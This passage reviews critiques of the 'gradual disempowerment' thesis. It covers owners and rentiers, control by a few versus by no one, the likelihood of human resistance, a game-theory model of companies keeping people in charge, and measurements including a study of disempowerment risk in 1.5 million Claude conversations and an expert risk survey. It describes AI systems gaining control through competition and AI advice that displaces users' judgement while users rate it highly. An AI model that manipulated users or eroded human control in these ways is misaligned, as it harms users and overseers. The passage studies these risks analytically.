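*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people would keep economic power after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they did earn wages, developers could quickly create more of them, and competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also take more than half of those wages in tax.

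This argument holds much better for owners than for everyone else. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own about two-thirds of all household wealth, and the poorer half own about 2.5%. Without wages or redistribution, most of the poorer half would have almost no income. The essay concedes this and predicts that economic power will become highly concentrated.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that humanity could not safely live as rentiers, taking the profits of an AI economy to which it contributes little. One reason is that property is worth something only while a state enforces people's rights to it. That is already true, but losing savings is more dangerous for rentiers than for workers, because rentiers may have no wages to fall back on. Owners also have to move their money into the companies that matter as the economy changes, and an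 index fund cannot do this for them if those companies are not publicly traded.

People can also own money without having a say in how it is used. British tax officials work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king cannot tell them what to collect. He can still formally refuse a new law, but no monarch has done so since 1708.

However, kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II fled the country in 1688. If owners resisted as hard, a system could not take their power quietly. British history therefore looks more like a struggle between rival groups than an unnoticed drift, although the monarchy lost much of its remaining influence peacefully after the fighting had shown that Parliament would win.

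Giving everyone an AI representative might protect people who own little. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that this would help only slightly, because companies and states pursue goals of their own. In the essay's hypothetical example, people have 60% of the agency in the world, and companies and states have 20% each. If we extend the example so that AI representatives double what people can do, while AI makes companies and states four times as effective, people could do twice as much as before, but their share would fall from 60% to 43%. The percentages are invented, and the example assumes that companies are separate from the people who own them, which the critics dispute.

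### Control by a few people, or by no one

Many critics of Kulveit and co-authors accept that most people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. The two outcomes can feel the same to a driver whose app has closed their account, but they call for different remedies.

| Situation | If a few people have control | If no one has control |
|---|---|---|
| A system's objective turns out to be harmful | Those people can change it but may not want to | People try to change it and fail, or cannot find out what it is |
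| Owners want to use the profits differently | They can | Their instructions have no effect, or cost them their position |
| Everyone else wants influence back | They need leverage over those in charge | They need to rebuild skills and institutions |
| Closest workplace example | Uber sets the rules for pay and scoring | No confirmed case |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Bales's distinction between three possible harms from AI. AI systems could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder for them to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. A billionaire could be disenfranchised without being dominated or incapacitated.

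The idea that nobody might be in charge is older than AI. In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because people who suffer under it can find no one to hold responsible. *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None* (Cordelli, 2026) offers an alternative to the view that the problem with capitalism is owners' power over people who must work for them to live. If markets already leave owners with little choice, AI could strengthen an existing form of rule by no one. But the contrast between American and European use of automated sanctions suggests that owners differ a great deal in how they treat workers, so someone must still be choosing.

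*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that, if developers can make AI do what they want, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than a few people gaining extreme power or AI causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A small group could gain extreme power without planning a coup, by letting competition remove everyone else's leverage.

The essay finds it hard to argue that such a small group would later lose control. But it describes how everyone could lose power together if about 20 leading AI companies compete and people who let AI systems pursue the systems' own preferences gain an advantage over those who do not. If an owner's share of everything that people control doubles from 1% to 2% while people's share of all resources falls from 100% to 40%, the owner overtakes the other owners but controls 0.8% of all resources instead of 1%.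 An owner who watches only the competition may not notice this loss.

Whether the owners would stop this depends on how much they could gain by breaking an agreement. Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year if both keep people in charge, and 1 a year once both have given it up. A company that gives it up alone earns 5 in that year, and then the other follows. Let δ be the value a company places on next year's earnings relative to this year's. Each company does better to keep to the agreement if

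δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Almost any company would meet that condition. If going alone brought a large lead and so earned 50 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to (50 − 3) / (50 − 1), or about 0.96. A company that discounts the future by 5% a year has a δ of about 0.95, so it would break the agreement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts cooperation because few companies and countries lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. That prediction is reasonable if no single move can bring a decisive lead and each side can check what the others are doing.

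The essay questions whether handing over control is bad at all. People can be selfish and incompetent, and AI that shared their aims might carry out those aims better than they could. This is a good argument for delegating, but not for giving up the ability to take decisions back. An owner who trusts a system loses little by keeping that ability and will need it if the trust turns out to be misplaced.

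### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. In Kulveit and co-authors' account, feedback only makes matters worse, and nothing counteracts it. Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, among other things. Many people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers.

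This is a fair criticism, but the examples do not settle the matter. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddite movement and hanged some of its members, and the machines stayed. The screenwriters won limits on AI when studios still needed people to write scripts. Past strikes cannot show what would happen in the future Kulveit and co-authors describe, when employers would no longer need the strikers and governments might no longer need human soldiers.

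However, people could act earlier, while they still have leverage. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before that AI exists. Predictions of disempowerment could then help prevent it. Jedlička does not claim to know when or whether this will happen, and allows that society could move gradually toward disempowerment for a long time before a revolt interrupts the process. A revolt could also fail and leave those in charge stronger.

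Countries may also take different paths. Kulveit and co-authors describe a global and permanent disempowerment, but Jedlička points out that the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. Workplace evidence offers some support for Jedlička's point. The Joint Research Centre linked some forms of algorithmic management to less autonomy mainly in Central and Eastern Europe, perhaps partly because of the industries there. Disempowerment would become global only if competition between countries removed such differences, and there is no good evidence yet on whether it would.

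Drawing conclusions about societies from workplaces is also risky. A company has a board, and its owners can sell or close it, but nobody can sell or close a society. Humans could firmly control every company and still produce a combined effect that nobody chose. For example, if each company replaced half its staff with AI, it would save on wages, but together the companies might lose many of the customers they depend on. Kulveit and co-authors could therefore be right even if humans kept control inside companies. One company losing control would not be enough to prove their argument, since a court or a competitor could still stop that company.

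### What researchers have measured

Sharma and colleagues made the first large attempt to measure disempowerment in people's use of AI. Two of the study's four authors also helped write the original gradual disempowerment paper, and the other two worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used a privacy-preserving tool to check 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could give the user false beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over a decision or action that ought to reflect the user's values.

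Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of being severely vulnerable. The dangers were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users had Claude write all their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

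Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The mix of users giving ratings may have changed over that period, so the increase does not show that Claude became more harmful. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than usual. This suggests that people can like advice that weakens their own judgement, so owners might not notice a loss of control. A chief executive may be no better than anyone else at spotting such advice.

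The study measured the potential for harm in single conversations, mostly without seeing what the user did next, and did not look at who makes decisions in companies. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection to the workplace. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI that works alone. If the people in those teams substitute the AI's judgement for their own, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. A manager who asks an assistant whom to promote and forwards the answer would be a small example, but nobody has measured how often managers do this.

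The only evidence on the risks to society as a whole is expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. In the survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

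The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics, a race that leads to unsafe AI, would cause a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures. The centralization of power was also among the five most severe risks. The experts still put its chance of causing a catastrophe above 10% if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks.

The experts rated the loss of human agency as a separate risk. With the same practical steps, they put its chance of causing a catastrophe between 5% and 10%, lower than for the centralization of power. This agrees with the critics who think control by a few people is more likely than control by no one. But the five-year limit may explain part of the difference, since a few people could seize power in that time, while a gradual loss of agency might take decades. One bad financial crisis could also pass the $100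 billion threshold, so experts who gave similar numbers may have had very different events in mind.
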